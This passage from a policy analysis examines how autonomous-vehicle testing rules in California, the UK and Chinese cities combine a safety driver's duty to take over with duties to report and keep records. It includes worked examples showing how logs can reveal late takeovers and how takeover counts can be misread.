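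The DMV can also request details of an incident after a credible report from the public or on a publicly accessible platform. A cyclist's helmet video might lead to an inquiry, and the department may ask the company to identify all incidents of the same type. This power is useful, but it depends on someone outside the vehicle noticing the near miss and reporting or publishing it.

### Does a bad decision count as a system failure?

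The misread pedestrian is the hardest of the five events, and probably the most important. Every sensor and computer may be working as designed, but the software has misidentified what is in front of the vehicle.

The word "malfunction" weighs against reporting such an event. In ordinary engineering use, a part malfunctions when it does not do what its designers specified, and software that follows its design to a bad result has arguably not malfunctioned. The definition also requires the problem to prevent reliable driving "on a sustained basis", and a company could argue that a one-second mistake does not do so.

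Another part of the rules strengthens this argument. California DMV lists what a company must address in its safety case, the structured argument that its system is safe enough, and names "functional safety" and "safety of the intended function" separately. The first concerns hazards that come from faults, such as a broken sensor, while the second concerns hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as software that cannot recognise a person pushing a bicycle. The department evidently knew the distinction, and it used the vocabulary of faults to define system failure.

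There are also good arguments for requiring companies to report the event. The definition covers degraded performance as well as complete failure, and its examples are not exhaustive. The listed causes include weather, traffic conditions and the actions of other road users, none of which requires a fault in the vehicle. Those categories make more sense if companies must also report situations that the system handled badly. A system that misreads pedestrians often enough is also not driving reliably.

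The DMV's stated purpose also supports the broader reading, since it wanted the data to reflect "actual performance issues". But the DMV never says directly whether a wrong decision by fault-free software is a malfunction, and a company that wants to report few events has an incentive to choose the narrow reading.

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian and then withheld braking by design, so arguably nothing malfunctioned. If the same situation had arisen in California and an attentive driver had braked in time, Uber would have had to report the takeover under the former rule, because safe operation plainly required it. Uber could have left it out under the narrow reading of the new rule.

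It would be a strange result if a rule designed to concentrate on safety-critical events omitted that one. The broader reading is therefore the better one, but the text does not compel it. The DMV could settle the question by adding a sentence to the definition:

> A system failure includes a failure to detect, classify, predict or respond safely to another road user, whether or not the company can identify a faulty component.

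The regulator would learn more under the broad reading, but the company would have more reason to discourage takeovers. If the narrow reading makes one takeover in ten reportable and the broad reading makes it one in two, the expected addition to the driver's cost of acting would rise from 3 to 15 on the earlier figures. The broad reading therefore needs to be paired with a duty to take over and records that show when a takeover was late.

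The narrow reading also has a drawback, because it restores the company discretion that the ban on using simulations was supposed to remove. The company's engineers ask whether the software malfunctioned rather than whether a takeover was necessary, and their answer can again determine whether the regulator hears about the event. In the comments on his 2019 post, brad warned that companies will always develop to the test if regulators are not careful, and companies can easily do that when the definition depends on their diagnosis of their own software.

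### Crashes after a last-second switch-off

A crash is harder to leave out of a report than a takeover, but a badly written rule could still allow it. If companies had to report only crashes that happened while the system was driving, they could leave out any crash in which the system switched off just before impact. Such a rule would have excluded the fatal crash in Tempe, where automated driving ended 0.02 seconds before the vehicle hit the pedestrian.

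Under a federal order, a crash can be reportable even if the driver took over just before it, because the order applies if the automated system was in use at any time during the previous 30 seconds. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, first issued this order, Standing General Order 2021-01, in 2021. The June 2025 version relaxed some deadlines and reporting thresholds but kept the 30-second rule.

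A driver who realises that a crash is coming has perhaps a second or two to act, so switching off the system at that point does not remove the duty to report. To take the crash outside the order, the driver would have to resume control more than 30 seconds beforehand. A vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres in that time. The driver would have had ample time to take charge of the vehicle, and the crash would usually provide little evidence about the automated system.

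The look-back period also gives drivers and companies a reason to favor early takeovers, which can prevent a crash, because a late takeover cannot keep the crash off the record. Reporting a crash does not settle who caused it. The company can still explain that the driver had been steering for 20 seconds or that another car ran a red light, and the regulator can judge the facts for itself.

California DMV requires testing companies to submit the full federal report for each crash in the state, within the federal deadlines. If NHTSA rescinds the order, California will continue to apply the June 2025 requirements. California DMV said it wanted consistency with established processes. Assembly Bill 3061 had used the same 30 seconds, both in the contents of its collision reports and in one of its deadlines.

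The rule on recording equipment is less carefully worded. A company must certify that the vehicle stores sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision that occurs "while the vehicle is operating in autonomous mode". On one reading, this requirement excludes a crash that follows a last-second takeover, although the company must still report it. The DMV probably intended the recorder to cover such crashes, and companies have their own reasons to keep the data. But the ambiguity matters because investigators of these crashes need to see when the driver noticed the hazard and when the takeover began. Applying the look-back period to the recorder as well would remove the doubt.

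The federal order also covers driver assistance, though with higher reporting thresholds, so it applies to some crashes in programmes like Tesla's that California's testing rules leave out. It does not cover the near misses that Tesla's former drivers described. If a driver brakes three feet from a cyclist and avoids a crash, the order does not require a report.

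## Comparing how other jurisdictions combine the two duties

Companies that test automated vehicles in the UK should log every takeover, but they don't have to report each one to a regulator. Beijing's trial rules have an outside body supervise tests and collect data on them, and Shanghai has proposed something similar. California relies on each company to identify the takeovers that followed a system failure. In the earlier model, these choices affect both the chance that somebody detects a late takeover (q) and what the driver loses by taking over (c).

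### The UK's "ready, able, and willing" driver

A company needs no permit to test an automated vehicle on UK roads, whatever the level of automation. According to the UK government's *Code of Practice* for automated vehicle trials, the law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance and a driver who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". Most of the rest of the code is guidance. The wording discussed here dates from November 2023, but the web page that introduces the code, the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), lists a revision on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements". Anyone applying the code should check the current text.

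California's rules have no equivalent of "willing". If an employer has told a driver to hold back until a crash is imminent, the driver is able to take over, but it is hard to call that driver willing. A prosecutor or a court could use the word against training like Tesla's without proving that any particular takeover came late. The word is less useful against a driver who waited half a second too long, because that driver can claim to have been willing throughout.

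Under the code, the driver is also responsible for the vehicle's safe operation in both modes, and should make sure that it obeys traffic law and be ready to override the system "if necessary". As in California, the driver is not required to take over at a particular moment, but should watch the road and the vehicle closely enough to resume control "even if the system does not issue a takeover demand". A driver who saw the cyclist and waited for an alert could not defend the delay by saying that none had sounded.

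The code's definitions are less carefully worded. They describe a conditionally automated vehicle, roughly SAE Level 3, as one whose safety driver "must respond to a system takeover demand", and an automated driving system as one that the driver does not need to monitor. Both descriptions fit a finished product better than a prototype. The main text forbids test drivers to look away while waiting for a takeover demand, but the definitions, read alone, suggest that they can. A jurisdiction borrowing the code should therefore state that these definitions do not reduce the driver's duties during a trial.

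Companies have to decide for themselves when a takeover is necessary. Their training should cover the hazardous situations a driver may meet and what to do in each. A company could do this with a list of planned takeovers like Aurora's, but it could also teach drivers to brake late. The UK government recommends that companies consider how to measure their drivers' performance, and does not warn them against counting takeovers. A company could follow that advice by rewarding the drivers who intervene least, which is the opposite of what a safety rule should encourage.

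The driver may also sit outside the vehicle if they can still resume control. A remote driver cannot be hurt in a crash, so L, the driver's own expected loss from one, is lower. If injury accounted for 20,000 of the 50,000 in the earlier example, a remote driver would take over only when waiting added more than a one-in-300 chance of a crash, compared with one in 500 for a driver in the seat. The signal also takes time, and during a delay of 0.2 seconds, for example, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 3 metres. Under the code, companies are to plan for signal delays, but it does not mention that remote drivers have less personal incentive to take over.

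*PAS 1881:2026*, the British Standards Institution's specification for the safety cases behind UK trials, addresses tests with a driver inside the vehicle. That driver must monitor continuously and have "the capability to intervene", so this specification too describes being able to intervene rather than actually intervening.

### What a UK log would show

The UK code is much stronger on record-keeping. It recommends that a test vehicle record its speed, acceleration, steering, braking, driving mode and software version at least ten times a second, along with sensor data on nearby road users. The vehicle should also log every driver intervention and its time. The recording of an incident should cover at least the 30 seconds before it and the 15 seconds after, preferably at 50 records a second.

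Such a log could reveal a late takeover that California's monthly report would not. In the earlier stopping example, a driver travelling at 15 metres per second who waited one second would start braking 18 metres from the obstacle. At ten records a second, the vehicle moves 1.5 metres between records, so an investigator could place the start of braking between 16.5 and 19.5 metres from the obstacle. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of between 5.8 and 6.8 metres per second squared. Even the lower figure is well above the 3.4 needed by a driver who acted at once, so the delay would still be clear despite the imprecision.

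The calculation works only if the log records where the obstacle was. If the software failed to detect the cyclist, she will not be in its list of objects, and the investigator will need raw sensor data or video to locate her. The code only suggests that companies consider video. Video should be compulsory for late takeovers after a missed detection, which are among the most important cases.

Companies should also monitor their drivers' awareness and record distraction, particularly just before a change between automated and manual driving. These records would help an investigator tell inattention from deliberate delay or misplaced trust.

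All these records stay with the company unless something goes wrong. Companies are expected to tell the police about reportable incidents and should arrange in advance for investigators to have immediate access to the data. They should also keep reports on the vehicle's performance and publish a shortened version of their safety case, but the code doesn't call for a count of takeovers. If a driver brakes a foot short of a cyclist and nobody complains, the log will probably never leave the company.

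Enforcement is correspondingly limited because there is no testing permit for a regulator to suspend. A company's failure to follow the code may count against it in legal proceedings, and the driver must obey the ordinary laws on driver behaviour while the system is driving. Penalties are most likely to follow a crash, so they do little to deter delayed takeovers. No rule requires a company to publish information about its takeovers.

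The UK government tries to limit the harm from one type of late takeover. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the vehicle should bring itself to a minimal risk condition as far as is reasonably possible. This would help when a driver has fallen asleep, but it would not have helped in Tempe, where the system did not request a takeover until 0.2 seconds before the impact.

In the UK, formal reporting begins once vehicles operate without a human driver. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* describes a new pilot scheme for such vehicles, which includes monitoring and reporting requirements. Applicants must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Records of takeovers in earlier trials would be useful evidence of this, and a company that kept the recommended logs could supply them. However, the company would choose which records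 to show, and no regulator would have seen them before.

### Outside supervision in Chinese cities

China's national rules for road tests took effect on 1 September 2021, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The ministries responsible for industry, public security and transport issued them to replace rules from 2018. Cities and provinces add their own detailed rules. The Chongqing Municipal Commission of Economy and Information Technology's *重庆市智能网联汽车高速公路测试管理细则（试行）* (2026) governs motorway tests of systems at Level 3 and above. It still cited the national rules as a basis in May 2026.

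The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's trial rules for road tests, *北京市自动驾驶车辆道路测试管理实施细则（试行）*, put an authorised third party in charge of supervision. The third party receives applications, arranges expert reviews, follows the tests, collects data and carries out daily checks. It does not employ the driver and has no takeover figures of its own to protect, but its independence would also depend on who pays it. The trade news site Laoyaoba reports that a broader city regulation came into force on 1 April 2025, so a company testing in Beijing now would have to check how much of the older arrangement still applies.

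The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范实施办法（修订稿）*, a draft for public comment, would cover tests of driver assistance and let officials entrust data collection and live monitoring to a city platform. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021), in force since February 2022, covers only more automated systems. If the city adopts the draft, a programme like Project Rodeo could no longer avoid the testing rules by presenting its software as driver assistance. The UK code and California's rules do not cover driver-assistance tests.

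In Shantou, a port city in Guangdong, a company must be able to monitor its test vehicles remotely in real time and to record, analyse and reconstruct events. These requirements appear in the municipal government's *道路测试与示范应用主体、驾驶人及车辆相关要求*, an annex to the city's rules, which also makes the company responsible for the test and requires it to be able to pay for any injury or damage. A person monitoring remotely might notice that a driver keeps braking late, but that person works for the same company as the driver and could just as easily complain that the driver keeps braking early.

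The table compares who can see what the driver does.

| | UK code | Beijing trial rules | Shanghai draft | Shantou rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors the tests? | The company | A third party authorised by the city | A city platform, if officials appoint it | The company, remotely and in real time |
| Who collects the data? | The company | The same third party | The same platform | The company |
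| How might a late takeover come to light? | The company's own review, or a police inquiry after an incident | The third party's data or daily checks | The platform's monitoring | The company's reconstruction of the event |
| What is the status of the text? | Guidance, alongside binding traffic law | Trial rules that predate the 2025 city regulation | Draft | Local requirements |

Outside supervision has not clearly ended the pressure on test drivers to delay taking over. In interviews published in 2023, after the national rules took effect, Chinese safety drivers described being told to be less sensitive to takeovers. The interviews don't establish what any supervisor could see at the time, so they are weak evidence against this kind of monitoring, but they suggest that a supervisor who collects data also has to check it for late takeovers.

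CGTN's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reported that on 14 April 2026 the three ministries called for a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and correction, with stronger safety supervision throughout testing. If companies inspect their own programmes, the campaign may catch tired drivers and faulty equipment, but it is less likely to catch delays in taking over that the companies asked for.

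### Public counts, private logs and live data

Test logs in the UK are private, so a company has no public takeover count to keep low. But the public must trust the company's own account of its tests, and the regulator learns about a dangerous fault only if the company mentions it or someone gets hurt.

Freedom of information law complicates the choice. In the UK, people can request information that public authorities hold, and the government reminds companies of this in the code. An authority can refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or inhibit frank discussion, but most exemptions are subject to a public interest test. A company that volunteers its takeover logs to a government department therefore runs some risk of seeing them published, which it could avoid by keeping them to itself. A regulator could reduce that risk by requiring every company to submit detailed records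 in confidence and publishing only combined figures.

If a company sends the vehicle's raw data automatically, the supervisor can check the company's judgement about which takeovers to report. The supervisor can also examine near misses that ended without a takeover, so waiting to take over would no longer hide an event.

Better detection also allows milder penalties. In the earlier example, a penalty of 1,000 was enough only if somebody detected more than one late takeover in 20. If a supervisor detects half of them, any penalty above 100 is enough. A milder penalty is also fairer to a driver whom a reviewer wrongly judged late.

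The type of data matters more than the amount. A feed of only the vehicle's position and driving mode would show every takeover but not whether it was late. It would provide the same information as the old disengagement count, minus the company's explanation of each event, and could make drivers more reluctant to brake. The supervisor needs the rest of the UK log to judge lateness.

At ten records a second, one vehicle produces 288,000 records in an eight-hour shift, and 50 vehicles produce 14.4 million, too many for anyone to read. A supervisor would need software to pick out hard braking and close approaches, then people to review a sample of those events along with some uneventful driving. The UK code already describes most of the necessary log, and Beijing's rules describe a body that could receive it, so a regulator would need to add little to combine the two.

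### The missing official rationale

No official text discussed here cites the incentive to delay as a reason for combining a duty to take over with a duty to report or record. The UK government's stated aims are safe trials, public confidence, cooperation between organisations and information sharing. The Chongqing rules are meant to support the car industry and speed up commercial use while controlling risk and protecting road safety. The argument that each duty needs the other is therefore an inference from how they work together.

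One sentence in the UK code comes close to addressing a reason for delay. The government advises, "Public trials should not be relied upon to provide the full range of scenarios", so companies should first test in simulation and on closed tracks. This weakens the case for letting a vehicle continue towards a cyclist to collect data. But the government gives this advice as a reason to prepare properly, and does not connect it with when a driver should brake.

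A legislature that accepts the inference could write it into the law, so that officials and courts interpret the two duties together:

> Drivers and companies may have reasons to delay a takeover, and a duty to report takeovers may add to those reasons. The duties to take over, keep records and report therefore apply together, and no company may meet one by weakening another.

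## Checking compliance and reading the published figures

Records deter late takeovers only if somebody examines them. An auditor can use a vehicle's logs to measure how late a single takeover came. The takeover totals that California published until 2026 cannot be used to measure this, and a company's total can improve because its drivers wait longer to take over.

### Reviewing one takeover

Suppose an auditor is reviewing a hard stop behind a cyclist who moved out to pass a parked van. When the cyclist began to move out, she was 21 metres ahead of the test vehicle and riding at 4 metres per second. The vehicle was travelling at 11 metres per second (25 miles an hour), so the gap was closing at 7 metres per second. The driver braked, and nobody was hurt.

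The auditor begins by putting the road video, cabin video, sensor data and control log on one clock. Each device may keep its own time, so the auditor looks for an event that appears in several of the recordings, such as braking, which raises brake pressure and makes the vehicle's nose dip. An error of 0.2 seconds would misplace the cyclist by 1.4 metres, more than the smallest gap between her and the vehicle, which is less than a metre.

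Next, the auditor marks the moment when a careful driver would have had reason to doubt the vehicle, which in this case is when she starts to move out. The auditor identifies that moment from the video or the raw sensor data, in case the software missed her.

The auditor then finds when the driver first moved the pedal or wheel. The logged time for the end of automated driving is a poor substitute because it may be slightly later. In this case the brakes came on 2.4 seconds after the cyclist moved out, when the gap was 4.2 metres.

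The time to collision and the braking needed to avoid a collision, both calculated from the closing speed, show how much margin the driver had left. The table compares this driver with one who braked after 0.8 seconds.

| | Brakes after 0.8 seconds | Brakes after 2.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 15.4 m | 4.2 m |
| Time to collision | 2.2 s | 0.6 s |
| Braking needed | 1.6 m/s² | 5.8 m/s² |

The driver braked at 7 metres per second squared, so the vehicle travelled another 3.5 metres and came within 0.7 metres of her. The auditor needs to know both the time left before a collision and the braking needed to avoid it. A vehicle creeping towards a stopped car at 2 metres per second is also 0.6 seconds from a collision when it is 1.2 metres away, but this isn't an emergency because it needs to brake at only 1.7 metres per second squared.

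The auditor then looks at how other drivers handled similar encounters on the same street. If colleagues in 20 such encounters braked with at least 2 seconds to spare, this driver is an exception. If most had less than a second to spare, the company may have taught them to wait. But comparing colleagues can't reveal a delay that all of them have learned, so the auditor also needs an outside benchmark, such as how the same drivers brake on that street when driving manually.

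The auditor looks for the cause only after this, using the cabin video, the training material and the driver's account. Finally, the auditor checks whether the company reported the takeover and whether its description matches the recording.

### Finding near misses without a takeover

Suppose the driver never touched the brake, and the vehicle braked by itself after the same 2.4 seconds. The gap, the time to collision and the braking needed would be the same, and the driver would have waited at least as long, but a count of takeovers would not include the event. To find such cases, the auditor has to search the records of all automated driving for hard braking and short times to collision, whether the driver or the vehicle braked.

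Time to collision doesn't work for close passes, because two parallel paths never meet. In *We should be worried about road testing safety metrics, not disengagements*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, notes that if a company reports only takeovers that prevented a simulated collision, it can leave out one where the vehicle would have missed a pedestrian by an inch. An auditor therefore has to measure the sideways gap as well.

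Koopman also imagines a driver who has been told to keep the numbers low and lets the vehicle run a red light late at night because the junction is empty. No measure of distance would detect this, so the auditor has to compare the vehicle's position with the signal's state. In the comments on *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, Brad Templeton, the blogger called brad earlier, adds unsafe lane changes, merges that force others to brake, and unintended drifting out of a lane. All of these can happen without a crash or a takeover.

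Detours may be easier to check. Under section 227.18, California DMV requires the driver of a heavy automated truck to switch to manual driving when conditions on the planned route force a detour. An auditor could compare road closures with the driving log. But the provision appears among limits on driverless testing and deployment, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover tests with a driver.

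### Why a falling takeover rate is ambiguous

A hypothetical company drives 100,000 miles in each of two years, on the same roads. A takeover is "needed" if, without it, the vehicle would have hit someone or forced them to swerve, and "too late" if that happened despite the takeover. In the first year, the drivers take over 400 times, and 40 of those takeovers are needed. The table shows two ways the number of takeovers could fall to 150 in the second year.

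| | First year | Second year: same software, drivers wait longer | Second year: better software, equally cautious drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| Needed and in time | 40 | 36 | 15 |
| Needed but too late | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Not needed | 360 | 110 | 135 |
| Miles per takeover | 250 | 667 | 667 |

Miles per takeover rise from 250 to 667 in both cases, but the software has improved in only one. In the other, drivers still need to take over once every 2,500 miles, and four of those takeovers now come too late. The company could even claim that its drivers had better judgement, because the share of takeovers that were needed rose from 10% to 27%.

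California's new system failure reports would be more accurate in this case. If all 40 needed takeovers followed malfunctions and the company reported each one, the total would be 40 in both years, correctly showing no progress, since the software did not change. The total still would not show that four takeovers were late.

An audit could find those four, but if the auditor picks 30 of the 150 takeovers at random, there is about a 41% chance of missing all four. The auditor is much more likely to find them by searching first for hard braking and small gaps, and can then use a random sample to check whether the search missed anything.

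### What California's figures contain

In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, the US Department of Transportation study cited earlier, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed the 14,778 disengagement reports that companies filed for 2022 and 2023. Drivers started about 89% of the disengagements in 2022 and 84% in 2023, which gives the average of 86%.

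To study the causes, the researchers relied on the companies' written descriptions. Most repeated stock phrases, and only 542 were distinct. The researchers read each distinct description, assigned it to a category and counted how often it recurred. They also trained language models and simpler classifiers on the 2022 descriptions and tested them on those from 2023. The largest category was prediction errors, mainly misjudging what other road users would do, at about 24% of reports with a known cause.

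The 86% shows how much the totals depend on drivers' willingness to act. Khan and colleagues note that many drivers were following instructions to disengage if they had any doubt, so the figure is not a software failure rate. It also does not show how many drivers were late.

The yearly totals are also easy to misread. Companies filed 8,216 reports for 2022 and 6,562 for 2023, a fall of 20%. But Apple filed about 73% of the 2022 reports and 49% of the 2023 reports. Without Apple, the total rose by about half, from roughly 2,235 to 3,368. Readers can't infer much about safety from either change without knowing the miles driven, the roads used and the instructions drivers were given.

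The reported causes also shifted as the mix of companies changed. Planning problems fell from 30% of reports to 9% in one year. Khan and colleagues attribute such swings partly to companies joining and leaving the programme and to changes in how they described events. One newcomer, Bosch, supplied 45% of the distinct descriptions for 2023.

An even larger break in the figures is likely now that system failure reports have replaced disengagement reports. Earlier research on the 2021 reports, summarised by Khan and colleagues, attributed 69% of disengagements to limits in what the system could do, such as missing an object or predicting the wrong path, and 14% to faults. If companies count only faults as malfunctions, the published number could fall by more than 80% even if no vehicle drives better.

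California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (February 2026) gives more than 9 million miles for the last full year of disengagement reporting. That is about twice the 4.5 million miles SFCTA gave for 2024, if both totals count the same kind of driving. The announcement gives no total for takeovers.

The California DMV also warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The reports leave out simulation, testing in other states, commercial service and all driver-assistance tests. A company that does its difficult testing in Arizona could therefore have an excellent record in California.

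### The dispute over ranking companies

Koopman's main objection is that the measure penalises companies whose drivers are quick to take over. He expects people under competitive pressure to convince themselves that it is safe not to take over in borderline cases, though he doesn't accuse anyone of cheating. Better driver training or starting to test in the rain could make a company's figure worse, while driving around an empty block at four in the morning could improve it.

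Templeton gives an example of a misleading change. Waymo's miles per disengagement fell sharply in the reports he reviewed in 2022, but the company had moved to a new vehicle and may also have shifted more testing to San Francisco's difficult streets. He also suspects that companies reporting more than about 2,000 miles per disengagement were counting only the takeovers they judged necessary for safety. If so, differences in companies' rankings reflect how they filter takeovers as much as how well their vehicles drive.

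The industry has made similar complaints. The law firm article *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* (Fenwick, 2020) quotes Waymo's statement that the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. It adds that companies have reason to avoid useful tests that require many takeovers, and that descriptions such as "perception discrepancy" could mean anything from a precaution to a dangerous malfunction. Companies have an obvious interest in escaping an unflattering measure, but Koopman and Templeton make much the same case on safety grounds.

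Small samples also make the figures hard to compare. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* lists the figures for 2016, when BMW reported one disengagement in 638 miles. If disengagements occur independently and at a steady rate, that result is compatible with a true average of anywhere from about 115 to 25,000 miles per disengagement, so ranking BMW against Waymo, which reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, would have been meaningless.

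Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, nonetheless makes a good case for publishing the reports. Its privacy director, John Simpson, called them "the only way the public can find out" what companies are doing in road tests. The group used the reports to argue that the vehicles still needed human drivers, citing trouble with construction zones, lane markings and cyclists. That argument doesn't depend on which company ranked first. Fenwick concedes that almost no other state required such reports and that companies disclosed little voluntarily.

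Local agencies also use the public data. SFCTA used the mileage totals to track vehicles as they moved from testing into commercial service in San Francisco. Cities have to plan streets and emergency access around these vehicles, and figures that only the state can see would be of little use to them.

### Collecting data without keeping score

Koopman wants states to stop requiring disengagement reports, but Uber's experience suggests that this would remove only part of the pressure on drivers to delay taking over. The company acknowledged "perverse incentives" in its own measures of progress, and it was counting interventions on Arizona roads, where California's reporting rule did not apply. A company can therefore create this pressure by making the number of takeovers a target, even if no regulator collects the figures. Drivers have much less reason to wait if engineers use the same records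 only to find faults.

So the main fault is using the number as a score. But a regulator that publishes each company's takeovers and miles should expect people to divide one by the other. Koopman finds it hard to blame them when developers are so secretive. The DMV's warning against comparisons won't prevent them, and the department adds to the pressure on companies by asking about their system failures when they apply for driverless permits.

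Templeton suggested a classification that would make the data more useful by separating dangerous behaviour that would have led to contact from traffic violations, excessive caution by the vehicle, and mistaken concern by the driver. He doubted that companies would apply it consistently without audits, or that the government needed to look inside their programmes as long as nobody was getting hurt. That test is too lax, because a series of near misses can precede an injury.

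A better approach would be to collect records of every takeover, publish the descriptions, and replace the takeover rate with two audited figures, the share of needed takeovers that came late and the number of near misses per mile. In the invented example, the share of late takeovers would rise from zero to 10% when the drivers waited longer. Companies could try to improve that figure too, but the easiest way would be to have drivers take over earlier. The companies would lose some data, but the cyclist wouldn't be endangered.

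### What the new data could expose

Only testing with a driver involves a test driver who could take over late, so data from the other permits are useful mainly for comparison. The table shows where the California DMV and its deployment rules require each kind of report.

| Data | Permits | What it could reveal about a late takeover |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Testing with a driver, commercial deployment | That a driver took over, but not how late |
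| Hard braking by the system | Testing with a driver, driverless testing | That a driver may have waited until the system braked |
| Miles travelled | All three | Nothing alone, but needed to calculate rates |
| Crashes | All three | A delay that ended in a crash, if investigators obtain the recordings |

Hard braking is the most promising of these, but companies have to report it only when the automated system brakes. In the review above, the driver cut the vehicle's speed by 7 metres per second in one second. If the system had braked that hard on a road with a limit of 35 miles an hour or more, the company would have had to report it. Because the driver braked instead, the company doesn't have to file a braking report, whatever the speed limit. The DMV could correct this by applying the same thresholds to the test driver's braking and including slower streets.

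Even without that change, the DMV could compare hard-braking rates under its two testing permits, one for testing with a driver and one for testing without. A cautious driver should prevent some hard stops by acting before the system does. If the same software brakes hard as often per mile on similar roads with a driver as without one, the drivers may be waiting too long. The comparison would require the software version, which the braking report does not include but the DMV can request.

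A fall in system failures alongside a rise in hard braking would be another warning sign of delay, because the system may make more emergency stops itself when drivers wait longer to take over. A software update that makes braking sharper could produce the same pattern, so the pattern would justify checking the logs but would not prove delay.

Gaps in the reports make cross-checking harder. The braking report identifies the vehicle and the mileage report gives each vehicle's total, but a system failure entry is not required to include a vehicle number, so the DMV would have to match events by time and place. The first braking report also appears to leave out the first 60 days of a new permit, when drivers may be least familiar with the system.

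California DMV said in its explanation of the final rules that it had dropped a requirement for companies applying for a driverless permit to explain the causes of each braking event. It considered the manual review too burdensome but kept the power to ask about individual incidents. This is reasonable for thousands of harmless stops, but it relies on department staff to notice the suspicious ones.

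Crash reports are the hardest to avoid and the least sensitive. In the invented example, the drivers took over late four times in 100,000 miles. If a cyclist swerved out of the way in two of those cases, those two might never appear in a crash report.

### When reports and logs disagree

The California DMV first has to obtain the logs. It may request up to 30 seconds of data from before a system failure, but its non-exhaustive list of examples does not include the driver's pedal movements or the cabin video. The department should explicitly request both, along with data from the seconds after the takeover began, because an auditor needs to see how hard the driver braked.

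Companies must keep sensor data from a crash for three years, but the section on system failures sets no retention period, so a company could delete the recording of a late takeover before anyone asked for it. Requiring companies to keep data from every takeover and near miss for three years would close this gap.

When no report covers an incident, the DMV can send the company a preliminary notice or a formal request. The company must make a good-faith effort to answer a preliminary notice, and must provide everything the department asks for in a formal request. The DMV can suspend the company's permit if the company does not respond in the time or manner specified.

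A company breaks the reporting rule if it leaves out of its report a takeover that its logs show followed a malfunction. The DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke a permit for any breach of the testing rules, without proof that the testing was unreasonably dangerous. The company would probably argue that no malfunction occurred. Companies must sign under penalty of perjury when they identify their test vehicles, but the reporting section does not require this for these monthly reports.

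If the logs show that a takeover was late but the company reported it accurately, the DMV would find it harder to punish the company. It would have to show an unreasonable risk or rely on section 227.24, which prohibits testing unless the driver has the task of supervising the vehicle, "including by performing the dynamic driving task as needed". A company that tells its drivers to hold back until a crash is imminent has arguably not given them that task. This argument would not work against a company whose driver waited too long without being told to.

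The testing rules provide for no fines, so the department may have the most leverage when a company applies for its next permit. The department can refuse a driverless testing permit because of a violation, and can ask for any further information it needs to assess safety. The company can demand a hearing within 60 days of a refusal, suspension or restriction, so the department needs evidence that will hold up there. A synchronised recording with a measured gap is much better evidence than an unusual monthly total.

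The rules do not provide for routine audits of takeover logs. However, a company applying to test with a driver must describe its safety case, including how it investigates incidents and finds their root causes, and the DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the description. As a first step, the DMV could use that review to ask each applicant how it searches for late takeovers and near misses, and how many it has found.
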